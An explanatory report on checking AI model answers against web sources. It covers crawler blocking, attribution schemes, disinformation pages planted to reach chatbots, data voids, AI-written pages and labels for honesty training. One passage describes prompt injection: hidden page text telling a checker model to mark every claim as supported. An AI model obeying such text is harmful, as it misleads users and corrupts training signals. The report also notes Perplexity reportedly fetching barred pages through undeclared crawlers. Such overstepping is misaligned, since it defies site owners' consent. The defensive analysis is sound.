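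Site owners can also block a crawler by having the server refuse any request that carries its name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused two Anthropic crawlers in this way. Liu et al. (2025) watched AI crawlers on sites the team controlled and, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a public web archive, obeyed robots.txt. In 2025, however, the internet company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had fetched pages from sites that barred its declared crawler, using software that did not identify itself. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a file that would set out consent and payment terms, cites this finding.

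It is unclear which of these rules should apply to a checker. When a checker opens a page to test an answer for a user, it does the same job as ChatGPT-User. When it opens the page to calculate a reward, the page affects the model's weights even if its text never enters the training data. A site owner who blocks GPTBot but allows ChatGPT-User has arguably permitted checks made for users and forbidden checks made in training. The two uses can already overlap because, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out, a page fetched for a user can end up in training data if the company trains on its users' conversations.

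### Licences, paywalls and databases

About 20% of websites use Cloudflare's services, so the company has a large influence on what crawlers can read. According to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*, it announced new default settings for 15 September 2026. On pages with advertisements, new customers' sites would admit search crawlers but block crawlers that collect training data or act as AI agents. A checker that opens pages for a user would probably count as an agent. Rijo's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reports that Cloudflare can also rewrite a customer's robots.txt file to match the customer's chosen settings.

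Some crawlers do several jobs, which makes it harder for sites to choose which uses to block. Google uses one crawler for both its search index and its AI features. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the publisher People Inc, said his company blocked almost every AI crawler except OpenAI's and Google's. He said it allowed OpenAI's because the two companies had a contract, and Google's because it could not block AI use without leaving Google search. *terms.txt* reports that mixed-use bots make more than a third of all classified crawler requests.

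Blocking has become a way to negotiate payment. Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals* describes two schemes. Under pay-per-crawl, an AI company pays to fetch a page; this scheme was still in closed testing in 2026. Under pay-per-use, the AI company pays when the material appears in an answer, and Cloudflare has begun testing this with the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) extends the idea to datasets and software tools, but as of July 2026 Cloudflare had only opened a waiting list.

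Until such schemes are common, access depends on which company has signed which contract. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in 2025, the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde* all admitted OpenAI's crawlers and barred others. If *Le Monde* alone reported a minister's remark, ChatGPT might be able to check it while Claude could not. Even under pay-per-use, a checker may read ten pages to reject one claim, and the pages' owners would earn nothing because none of the ten would appear in the answer.

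Paywalls and logins can hide the part of a page that matters. A search engine may list only the headline and opening lines of a subscriber-only article. These could support the claim that a company lost money, but not that it lost £40 million. Search engines also find pages mostly by following links, so they miss database records that a court or company register displays only after someone fills in a form. A developer can connect a model directly to such a database if the operator permits it, but somebody has to build each connection.

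### Knowledge that nobody has published

Many ordinary facts have never been on a public page. A hospital knows how many of its patients reacted badly to a treatment, a manufacturer knows how many parts failed inspection last week, and a landlord knows whether a tenant has paid the rent. OpenMined's *What is Broad Listening?* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take a medicine. They would like to hear from everyone who has taken it, but a web search returns summaries of clinical trials and a handful of reviews that may be fake.

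OpenMined is a non-profit that develops software for using private data without copying it. Its executive director Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm argue in the essay *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* that the world holds about 180 zettabytes of data, over a million times more than developers have used to train leading models. That total counts every stored byte, but the training sets they compare it with are text. OpenMined's position paper, *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, estimates that people write about 55 quadrillion tokens a year. The largest training sets it cites have 20 trillion tokens, so the gap for text is roughly 2,750-fold, far smaller than a millionfold.

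The total amount of data matters less for grounding than for training. Checking a claim about one patient requires that patient's record, no matter how many other records are available.

The position paper blames two features of current AI for owners' refusal to share. The first is copying, since a hospital that hands over its records cannot control their later use. The second, which the paper calls the addition problem, is that training adds many small adjustments from every source into the same weights, so the sources' contributions cannot be separated afterward. Similarly, someone who sees only the number 7 cannot tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. An owner therefore has to support all of the model's future outputs or none, and most choose none.

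### Attribution-based control

OpenMined's remedy is attribution-based control, which means that data owners can decide which of an AI system's predictions their data supports, and users can decide which sources each prediction relies on. OpenMined's *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* describes the resulting kind of system, in which owners would keep their private repositories and release limited findings over a network on their own terms. A newspaper, for example, might release the evidence behind an article without releasing the article.

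To make this possible, the position paper proposes dividing a model in two. A shared part would hold grammar, logic and other patterns common to nearly all sources. Knowledge specific to a source would stay in separate sections or databases, so that the system could include or leave out each source for each answer. The paper's main evidence is RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters that looks up passages in an external database and matched the performance of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. RETRO shows that a model can keep much of its knowledge outside its weights, but not that thousands of independent owners could each control a share of that knowledge.

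Trask and Strahm describe how a question would travel through such a system:

1. The user's software encrypts the question and sends it to the owners of the relevant parts of the model.
2. Each owner's part runs in a secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor that hides the computation even from whoever operates the machine. The owner does not see the question.
3. Secure multi-party computation, a method that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, combines the outputs.
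4. Cryptographic proofs show that each computation ran correctly, without revealing the data.
5. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to results, stops people from reconstructing individual records by asking many questions.

The second step is hard to reconcile with the promise that owners choose which predictions to support, since an owner can't judge a question it can't see. The owner would have to write rules in advance for a program in the enclave to apply. OpenMined envisages such rules, but they give the owner less precise control than judging each case, and a badly drafted one could release something the owner would have refused.

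OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* also attributes hallucination to models combining unrelated pieces of data, and calls this inherent to the lack of attribution. The argument is plausible for one kind of error. If a medical student could restrict an answer to peer-reviewed journals, a rumour from a forum would be less likely to enter it. But a model can also misread a good source, and GopherCite's answer about Red Bull came with an accurate quotation. OpenMined reports no experiment comparing hallucination with and without attribution-based control, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

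Some parts of the system already exist. OpenMined says its Syft software provides the protocol through which owners set conditions and release results. Enclaves, multi-party computation and differential privacy are working technologies. Trask and Strahm call the whole system "an achievable present reality", but they also write that nobody has yet assembled the components. They compare the extra computation to that required by HTTPS, which encrypts ordinary web pages. This seems optimistic, because their design also uses homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted numbers and is usually far slower than ordinary calculation. They give no measurements for a complete system.

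The position paper is more cautious and lists three assumptions that need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, divide the latter by source, and recombine the pieces efficiently. It also reports that some of the techniques reduce accuracy. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, differential privacy cut one model's accuracy from 98.3% to 90%, although another method lost less than a percentage point. Neither result is strong evidence of how well a language model would answer questions.

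Researchers outside OpenMined see a wider problem. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call attribution for language models "still largely unsolved". They conclude that no single technical scheme can satisfy authors, publishers, AI companies and readers, who want different things from attribution.

### The Sovereign Context Protocol

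A simpler design leaves the model unchanged and records what it reads. In *Sovereign Context Protocol*, Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro (2026) propose a standard channel through which language models would fetch the work of writers, photographers and other creators. They based it on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools.

When an AI company requests an article, the server checks the company's identity, finds the article, attaches a licence, and logs the request before sending the text. If the logging fails, so does the request. The default licence expires after 30 days and lets the model use the text to answer a question, but forbids keeping it or training on it. A developer who wanted to use the text to calculate training rewards would probably have to negotiate different terms.

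The log also determines payment. If the system has revenue R to distribute, creator c receives

share(c) = R × w_c / (sum of w over all creators),

where w_c adds up, over every access to c's work, the size of the response in bytes multiplied by a weight for the type of request. This rewards length. A 200-byte entry giving the date that settles a claim would earn a hundredth as much as a 20,000-byte travel post fetched by the same type of request, even if the post contributed nothing to the answer.

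Panchigar and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot stop a company from keeping a copy, but they argue that the log makes such violations detectable. However, the log records only what the server sent, so a creator would still have to find the forbidden copy before tracing it to a customer. The team has built a working version and tested it on about 120 invented items from 10 creators. Typical requests took 14 to 45 milliseconds, which suggests that logging need not slow answers much, at least at that scale.

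### One question for a hospital

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant how often patients at one hospital had serious bleeding after taking a certain blood thinner with a certain antibiotic. The hospital's records show that six of the 40 patients who took both drugs (15%) had serious bleeding. The hospital has published nothing on this and will not let copies of its records leave the building.

The Sovereign Context Protocol doesn't fit this case, because it sends material to the customer. The hospital could prepare and license a summary, but somebody would have to anticipate the question. The protocol suits owners who are willing to send out their work and want to know who reads it, such as a newspaper with a paywall.

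Attribution-based control was designed for cases like this one, but the answer's reliability depends on what runs inside the hospital's enclave. Trask and Strahm describe owners training their own parts of a model there. A neural network trained on the records might answer "15%" or give a plausible wrong number, and in either case the system would correctly attribute the answer to the hospital. A dependable answer would need a program that searches the records and counts the patients. The position paper allows for such direct queries as well as trained parts.

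Differential privacy would then blur the count. A common method adds random noise whose typical size is 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives patients stronger protection. The chance that the reported count is within t patients of the true one is

1 − e^(−εt).

The hospital's answer would be within two patients of the true count of six about 63% of the time with ε at 0.5, and 18% of the time with ε at 0.1. The same noise would hardly matter if 600 of 4,000 patients had bled. The method works well for common events but poorly for rare ones, for which a doctor is least likely to find published figures.

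A checker in a training run would face a further limit, because each new noisy answer reveals a little more about the patients. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a hundred different questions at 0.5 each would total 50, which offers almost no guarantee of privacy. The hospital could reuse an old answer without revealing anything more, but it couldn't keep answering new questions about the same patients indefinitely.

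Even a perfect system would leave the hospital in control of what it discloses. The hospital might allow questions about drug interactions but refuse questions about infections after its own operations. Cryptographic proofs could show that the system correctly counted the bleeds in the stored records, but not that nurses had recorded every bleed, and the doctor could not inspect the records to check.

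### When a search finds nothing

Without access to the hospital, a checker that tests the 15% figure will find nothing. How much this should lower confidence in the claim depends on how likely the checker was to find support if the claim were true. Call that chance r, and let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search. If a search never finds support for a false claim, then after an empty search

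P(claim is true) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

Suppose p is 0.7. For a claim that a famous football team won yesterday's final, r might be 0.99, and an empty search lowers the probability to about 2%. For the hospital's figure, r might be 0.01, and an empty search lowers the probability only from 70% to 69.8%. The sources the checker can reach would probably not contain the figure even if it were true, so failing to find it is hardly evidence that it is false.

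Crawler blocking puts many published claims between these extremes. If only one local newspaper reported a council vote, and it has an even chance of blocking the checker, r is at most 0.5, and an empty search leaves about a 54% probability that the claim is true. If three newspapers reported the vote and each decided independently whether to block crawlers, r could be as high as 0.875, and the probability would fall to 23%. If one owner set the policy for all three, r would return to 0.5.

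A checker that finds no support for a claim can still provide useful information if it records why. A refused request, a login form and a page that loads normally but doesn't mention the claim are different results, and labeling them all "unsupported" would hide the difference. Letting every unsupported claim pass in training would be no better, because it would reward the model for making up claims that nobody can contradict.

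Developers could estimate r for each kind of claim by giving the checker statements they know to be true and counting how often it finds support. They could collect such statements about council votes from the minutes, but for hospital statistics they would need the hospital's cooperation, which they already lack.

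## Sources that are false, outdated, manipulated or written by machines

A search that finds a supporting page can also mislead a checker, because the page may be out of date, repeat another site's mistake, or exist because somebody wanted an AI system to find it. The formula for an empty search assumed that a search never finds support for a false claim. Let f be the chance that it does. As before, p is the probability that the claim is true before the search, and r is the chance of finding support if it is true. After a search that finds support,

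P(claim is true) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a checker finds support for 90% of true claims. Finding support raises that chance to 98% if the checker also finds support for 2% of false claims, but only to 75% if it finds support for 30% of them. Developers can estimate the rate for false claims by giving the checker statements they know to be false. The estimate will be too low for claims that someone is actively promoting, because nobody promotes invented test statements.

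### Facts that change

A page can be accurate when written and wrong a year later. If facts of a certain kind change at random, once every L years on average, the chance that a page written t years ago is still right is about e^(−t/L). For an office whose holder changes every four years on average, that chance is 78% for a one-year-old page and 47% for a three-year-old one. The formula is crude, since elections don't happen at random, but it shows why no single age limit suits every claim. An old page is good enough for the boiling point of ethanol but useless for the asylum allowance, which Gemini and Claude got wrong in Full Fact's test more than a year after the government had replaced the old rate.

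Many pages carry no date, and a date can mislead when there is one. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is an encyclopedia that the chatbot Grok writes and edits. Its articles carry a label saying that Grok has fact-checked them and a timestamp of the last update, according to the Indian Express article *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*. In August 2026, Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reported on an investigation by the legal affairs site Lawfare, which found that Grokipedia had largely stopped accepting updates in April. Its article on SpaceX did not mention that the company had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Users began suggesting the edit the next day, but their requests stayed "in review". The pause probably did no harm to most of the site's 5.9 million pages, such as the one on Alexander the Great, but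 a checker cannot tell from an April timestamp whether an article has become outdated since, as the one on SpaceX had.

Breaking news causes the opposite problem, because the newest page contradicts both the older pages and the model's weights. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, gave several leading models accurate reports of South Korea's declaration of martial law in December 2024. According to its *Frontier AI Grand Challenge Problems*, the models placed the events in a different country, often one with a past coup or declaration of martial law, or replaced the head of state with one from such a country. GDELT doesn't give a failure rate or name the models, which newer ones have since replaced. In the BBC news test of February 2026, models overrode the evidence they had retrieved in only about 1% of answers, so this error is probably much rarer now.

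GDELT argues that giving a model current text provides recency, but that grounding also requires comparing the output with that text. In its early work on summaries, it ran a model several times, measured how far each output was from the original in meaning, and kept the closest. If none was close enough, the system produced nothing. GDELT has also tried checking that the names, numbers and places match. Such a comparison would have caught the misplaced coup. It would not catch errors that came from an outdated or false page, because the output would match the page.

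The best general remedy is to date every claim and to look up fast-changing facts in a record that somebody is obliged to maintain, such as the government's page of benefit rates. Labels used in training also need dates, because a label that marked "Keir Starmer is prime minister" as true became wrong in July 2026. Preferring the newest page is risky in the first hours after an event. After the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information, and searches for the town's name returned those claims.

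### Ten pages from one report

When sources disagree, the obvious method is to count them, but this fails if the pages copy one another. Suppose a news agency reports that a factory had ignored a safety warning before a fire, and nine other sites rewrite the story. Suppose also that a reporter who looks into such a claim is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, k independent reports in favour of the claim give odds of

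4^k to 1.

The ten pages contain one report, so the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. Two reporters who investigated separately would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A checker that treated the ten pages as independent would get odds of more than a million to 1.

The error is worse when the two kinds of evidence conflict. If both independent reporters found there had been no warning, and each denial counts for as much as the agency's report, the odds are 1 to 4. The claim is then probably false, but a majority vote would favour it by ten pages to two.

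Language models make it easy to rewrite web pages, and the rewritten pages may rank above the originals. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) simulated this with 1,000 questions from a standard search dataset. For each question, the researchers collected ten pages through Google. They then had a small OpenAI model write twenty more, each merging a random selection of the original ten and using keywords chosen to raise its search ranking. They added the new pages to the pool one at a time. Once the new pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, whether the pages were ranked by BM25, a conventional keyword method, or by a language model. The new pages also supplied 87% of the citations in the answers under BM25 and 82% under the language model.

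Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and rising from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. The likely reason is that the rewritten pages contained the right answer more often than the originals (66.8% against 51.7%), because each drew on several of them. The rewriting therefore did little harm to someone who only wants the answer. But a checker counting agreement would have found up to thirty pages where there were originally only ten. Yu and colleagues did not test what happens when the originals share an error, which is when the extra pages would do the most damage.

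To avoid counting copies as independent sources, a system can group pages by origin and count the groups. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, describes such a system, called provenance tracing. It would split documents into single claims, trace each citation to its source document, and estimate the likelihood of a link where none is cited. It would then score each claim by the quality of the sources in its chain and penalise sites that cite one another in a circle. A shared misprint or unusual phrase can reveal a copy even when neither page cites its source.

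Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that errors would build up as the system repeatedly applied a language model along a chain. If the system identified each link correctly 95% of the time, it would trace a five-link chain without error about 77% of the time. Some chains also end with an anonymous official or an unpublished document, and two newspapers that spoke to the same official would look independent. When the origins are independent and disagree, a checker can do little better than report both figures with their dates and definitions.

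### Pages planted for AI systems to find

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about training a language model, summarises the later investigations. The network, known as Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into language models' training data rather than to attract human readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated false stories from the network in about a third of responses.

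That figure probably applies to questions about the network's own stories and is weak evidence about ordinary use. Vykopal and colleagues also took their questions about the war in Ukraine from Russian disinformation campaigns. They found that the share of rated citations going to low-credibility sources ranged from 1.5% for Perplexity to 4.6% for GPT-4o. Across all the assistants, they counted around 130 citations of disinformation sites on this topic, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. The count does not record whether the assistant accepted the page's claims, so some of these citations may have accompanied a correction.

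Such sites may appear in chatbot answers because networks flood the web with articles, or because reliable sources have written nothing on the topic. The two explanations call for different defences. If flooding is the cause, developers should find the networks and remove them. Researchers call the second case a data void, a search term for which little or no content exists. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a study by Alyukov and colleagues attributed the Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to data voids and not to flooding.

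Guerra and colleagues tested whether a single web page could get a false claim into a model's answers when little else had been published on the subject. They invented 56 harmless false claims, such as one that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. They then published one page on each claim and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the tests. Only 26.8% of the content that the models cited or used came with a warning, so false material appeared without a warning in roughly 22% of all tests. Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly at most.

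Whether search engines had found the page mattered far more than the tone of the question. The team put 20 pages on an established website, and 21 on new sites whose addresses it submitted to Google by hand. These 41 pages succeeded in 42.3% of tests, which implies that the other 15, on new sites that nobody submitted, almost never did. Submitting a page is easy, so this is a weak barrier. The team assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about the invented term, and did not test claims on which good pages exist.

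Yu and colleagues tested that case in a second experiment, in which a model wrote misleading pages with plausible but wrong names and numbers, and these were added to the ten ordinary pages for each question. When the false pages made up two-thirds of the pool, BM25 gave them 19% of the top ten places, and the language-model ranker gave them fewer than 0.1%. The model writing the answers almost never cited them, though accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but together they favour the data-void explanation, because false pages did well without competition but poorly against ordinary pages, even when they outnumbered them two to one.

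In a void, finding support may count against a claim. Suppose users ask about true and false obscure claims equally often, and a search can find a supporting page for only one in ten of the true ones. Suppose also that someone has planted a page for half of the false ones, and that the search finds it 42% of the time, as in the experiment. Then r is 0.1 and f is 0.21, and a claim with support has only a 32% chance of being true. These proportions are invented, but a checker probably should not treat one supporting page on an obscure topic as confirmation. It could require a second independent origin, but it would then reject true stories that only one local newspaper reported.

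Signs that a page was carefully written offer little protection against false sources. Guerra and colleagues used a separate set of search questions to compare the pages that ChatGPT retrieved with relevant pages that it missed. Accurate technical terms and statistics were each associated with about twice the odds of retrieval, and citations in the text with odds a third higher. Clear provenance, such as a named author, contact details and a date, was associated with 12% lower odds. These are correlations for a single assistant, and an attacker can easily add statistics and citations to a false page.

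Companies have reasons to plant pages too. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, mention brands that publish AI-written lists of the best products and rank themselves first. A checker may find no false statement on such a page, because "best" is a matter of opinion, but the page can still determine what an assistant recommends.

A page can also contain instructions meant for the model, sometimes in text that browsers don't display. The model receives the page and its user's request as one stream of tokens, so it may follow the page's text as if the user had written it. Such an instruction could tell a checker to mark every claim as supported. Developers can strip out hidden text, train models to ignore instructions in fetched pages, and limit the checker to returning a verdict. These measures reduce the risk but can't remove it, because the model has no strict boundary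 between its instructions and the text it is assessing.

### Pages written by language models

Machine-written text is now common on the web, although estimates differ widely.

| Study | Material | Share with signs of AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% |
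| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pages cited by four assistants | About 16% |

The first two rows come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), and the third from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Both teams sampled the Common Crawl archive and used the same detection program. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the detector's mistakes, including AI text it misses, which probably explains much of the gap between 10% and 24%. The difference in languages makes the gap harder to explain, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

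Assistants often cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through an AI-text detector. The detector classed 27.8% of Copilot's sources as AI-generated, compared with 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. It missed 31% of the articles in a separate sample from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among those the assistants cited, about 23% of all the cited pages would be AI-generated.

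It is less clear whether assistants favor these pages or simply find many of them. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports a study by Kakimov and colleagues of questions that bear on health or money. In that study, Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after the team adjusted for the pages' search ranking.

A page written by AI is not necessarily false. infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026) quotes a study of the web up to mid-2025 that found no statistically significant evidence that more AI text had lowered factual accuracy. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 queries in March and April 2026 and found that the sites AI Overviews cited were more credible than the ordinary results on the same page.

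A checker faces a more specific danger, circular confirmation. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, a website publishes the answer, and the checker later finds that page when it tests the same claim. The page would agree with the model whether or not the year was right, so the agreement is not evidence that the year is right. But the checker will count it as support unless it can identify where the page came from. A correction may not stop this. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) explains that an article can preserve an error by attributing it to someone, and later writers can copy the error from that article even after a correction has appeared elsewhere.

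In one documented case, one company's model relied on the output of another's. GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times when The Guardian asked it more than a dozen questions, The Indian Express reports. One answer repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness at David Irving's trial. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when The Guardian prompted it to repeat misinformation on well-known subjects such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. It did so on more obscure subjects, as the data-void explanation would predict.

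The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk's Grokipedia* gives two estimates of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia. The marketing company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, compared with nearly 2.9 million for English Wikipedia. Another company, Profound, found that Grokipedia made up 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted links, but that alone would not explain a hundredfold difference, so the two companies' prompts must have differed a good deal.

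Yu and colleagues suggest filtering pages before they enter a search index, for example by flagging fluent text that attributes few of its claims to sources. This would also remove many honest pages by people who write well and cite nothing, and a publisher could evade the filter by adding citations. Favouring prominent sites would help a little, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% of those on the least linked. But the least linked sites include local organisations and small businesses, which are often the only source on their own affairs.

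### Ratings, track records and curated collections

The simplest way to account for unreliable sources is to use existing website ratings. Vykopal and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 domains, and excluded unrated sites. An audit can exclude those sites, but a checker has to return a verdict even when the only relevant page is on one of them. GPT-5 alone cited 2,425 domains in their study. Each rating also covers a whole site, but a newspaper may be reliable on football results and careless about medicine.

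Track records are more precise. Forethought proposes compiling the past statements of a person or organisation and scoring a sample of them. Factual claims would count as reliable if they agreed with primary sources, predictions if they came true, and promises if the speaker kept them. Users could see a separate score for each topic. Forethought estimates that a track record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person, which is affordable if many readers share the result.

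Small samples limit how precisely such a system could score publishers. If an outlet got 95 of 100 sampled claims right, its true accuracy is probably between 89% and 98%. A new outlet that got all five of its claims right could still have a true accuracy as low as 48%. Established publishers would therefore have an advantage unrelated to honesty. Publishers could also game the scores. Forethought notes that scoring could reward dull statements and encourage people to delete old ones that turned out badly, and it proposes tracking deletions and novelty as well. A propagandist could still build up a high score with years of accurate weather reports before publishing an important false story.

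Curated collections avoid most of this because people choose the documents in advance. Models were far more accurate on political claims when DeVerna and colleagues gave them fact-checkers' summaries. Curated collections suit material such as a hospital's drug guidelines or a country's statutes, where a recognised body maintains the text. They can't cover every claim users raise, and someone has to keep them current.

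### Who decides which sources count

Each of these remedies requires a person or institution to judge sources, and that judgement affects every answer. Vykopal and colleagues classified government websites as credible, which is reasonable for benefit rates but harder to defend for the number of civilians killed by that government's army. They also cite Yang (2025), which found that the news outlets cited by AI search systems lean liberal. A conservative reader may conclude that the systems are biased. A defender may reply that the systems cite the outlets with the best record for accuracy, but that reply depends on ratings the reader may also reject.

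The TildeOpen team openly removed domains sanctioned under European Union law, including the Pravda network, from the model's training text, along with sites on public blacklists and on the team's own blacklist. It argues that the scale of the propaganda justified special treatment, and it believes that no developer had previously filtered training data in this way. Following a legal list makes the decision easy to explain, but the quality of the decision depends on the government that wrote the list. A developer elsewhere could use the same procedure with a list from a government that bans independent newspapers.

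Search companies already choose which sources to show, so leaving sources unrated would not make a model neutral. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of Google's own results, so Google evidently selects them by some other method. *User First Intelligence* summarises a study by Grossman and colleagues, which found that Google's AI systems favoured Google-owned content. Outsiders can at least examine a published rating list, but they can only infer Google's selection method from its results.

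Forethought suggests letting users choose their own trusted sources and marking contested claims as controversial. It also wants to extend Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Requiring such broad support guards against control by one side, but a false belief that both sides share would pass because the system measures agreement.

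Letting users choose their sources solves only part of the problem for full network grounding. An assistant can apply a different source list for each user when it answers, but a training run produces one set of weights, so its labels have to follow one policy. A developer could train only on claims that get the same verdict under source lists from opposing sides, and leave the rest unlabelled. The developer could measure how much this excludes by running the checker on the same claims with each list and counting the verdicts that differ. The excluded share might well be small, since most claims concern things like opening hours and release dates, but it would include many of the political claims for which people most want a neutral check.

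## The argument that honesty training needs labels from outside the model

Disputes over source lists matter for training only if training needs sources at all. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Whether a model should have abstained, was rightly confident or deceived someone depends on facts that the text of its answer does not contain.
2. Training at scale needs an automatic label for each new output.
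3. The labels that developers already have do not cover open-ended claims.
4. Live sources could cover them.

The argument's conclusion is that without live sources, developers have no training signal that works at scale for abstention, calibration and non-deception. The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because there are at least five other ways to label an answer, and some cost almost nothing.

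### Facts outside the text

Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1932 and adds that it is 90% sure. If the bridge opened in 1937, the model should have been less confident, but its answer would read the same. Training that used only the answer's text could make the model sound cautious without teaching it when to be cautious.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved, in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, that for most collections of possible truths, no detector can determine whether a model hallucinates if it sees only true examples. In their setup, a model hallucinates if it can produce any statement outside the set of true ones. The detector receives true statements one at a time, can test whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually settle on the right verdict.

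For example, suppose a model produces an endless numbered list of statements, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. A detector is given only true examples. If it keeps getting statements 1 to 10, it must eventually classify the rest as false, or it would be wrong when n is 10. But statement 11 may then appear among the true examples, and later statement 12, so the detector may never settle on an answer. A single statement labelled false would solve this by putting an upper limit on n.

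Karbasi and colleagues also proved that detection is always possible with labelled examples of both true and false statements. Their proof assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that the detector has unlimited time, and that every statement eventually gets a label. The theorem therefore supports the need for labelled falsehoods, but it doesn't show how many a real system needs, or whether they should come from the web or from an expert.

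### The number of labels

Reinforcement learning scores answers the model has just written, and those answers change as the weights do, so old labels soon stop applying. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small model on about 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. They cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer, so checking every answer in that run would cost about $64,000. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, describe a larger run at the Chinese company Baidu. The run's settings imply about 212,000 answers, which would cost nearly $850,000 to check at the same price. Training would also have to stop after every batch while people checked the answers.

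### Five other kinds of label

Human raters give their own judgement after whatever research they chose to do. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes experiments in which online workers rated the truth of political statements and gave a web page as evidence. For the statements that workers most often misjudged, random answers made up about 15% of the judgements in the first batch and 75% in the fourth. One worker's evidence was a Wikipedia article defining truthfulness. Careful raters do better, but they also find out what is true largely by searching, so using them is mostly a slow and expensive way to consult the same sources.

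An answer key shows whether an output matches an answer somebody prepared earlier. This works well in mathematics and for short factual questions. If the question is who painted *The Milkmaid*, the key will contain "Vermeer". But if a model adds that he died in Delft in 1675, the key can't show whether that is true. The labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguish a detail that is absent from the reference answer from one that contradicts it, and only a contradiction counts against the model automatically. But they also require the judging model to flag any specific detail that is false, such as a wrong date. If the key doesn't mention the detail, the judge has to rely on its own weights or search.

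A language model that judges without searching checks claims against its own weights. It can label any claim quickly, but Chen and colleagues consider it inadequate for long answers because it too is prone to hallucinate. It may also share the misconceptions of the model it judges, since both probably learned from much the same text.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ provide about as much information as

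n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. That gives 3.5 for the ten judges, and even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher still among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

Shared errors can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

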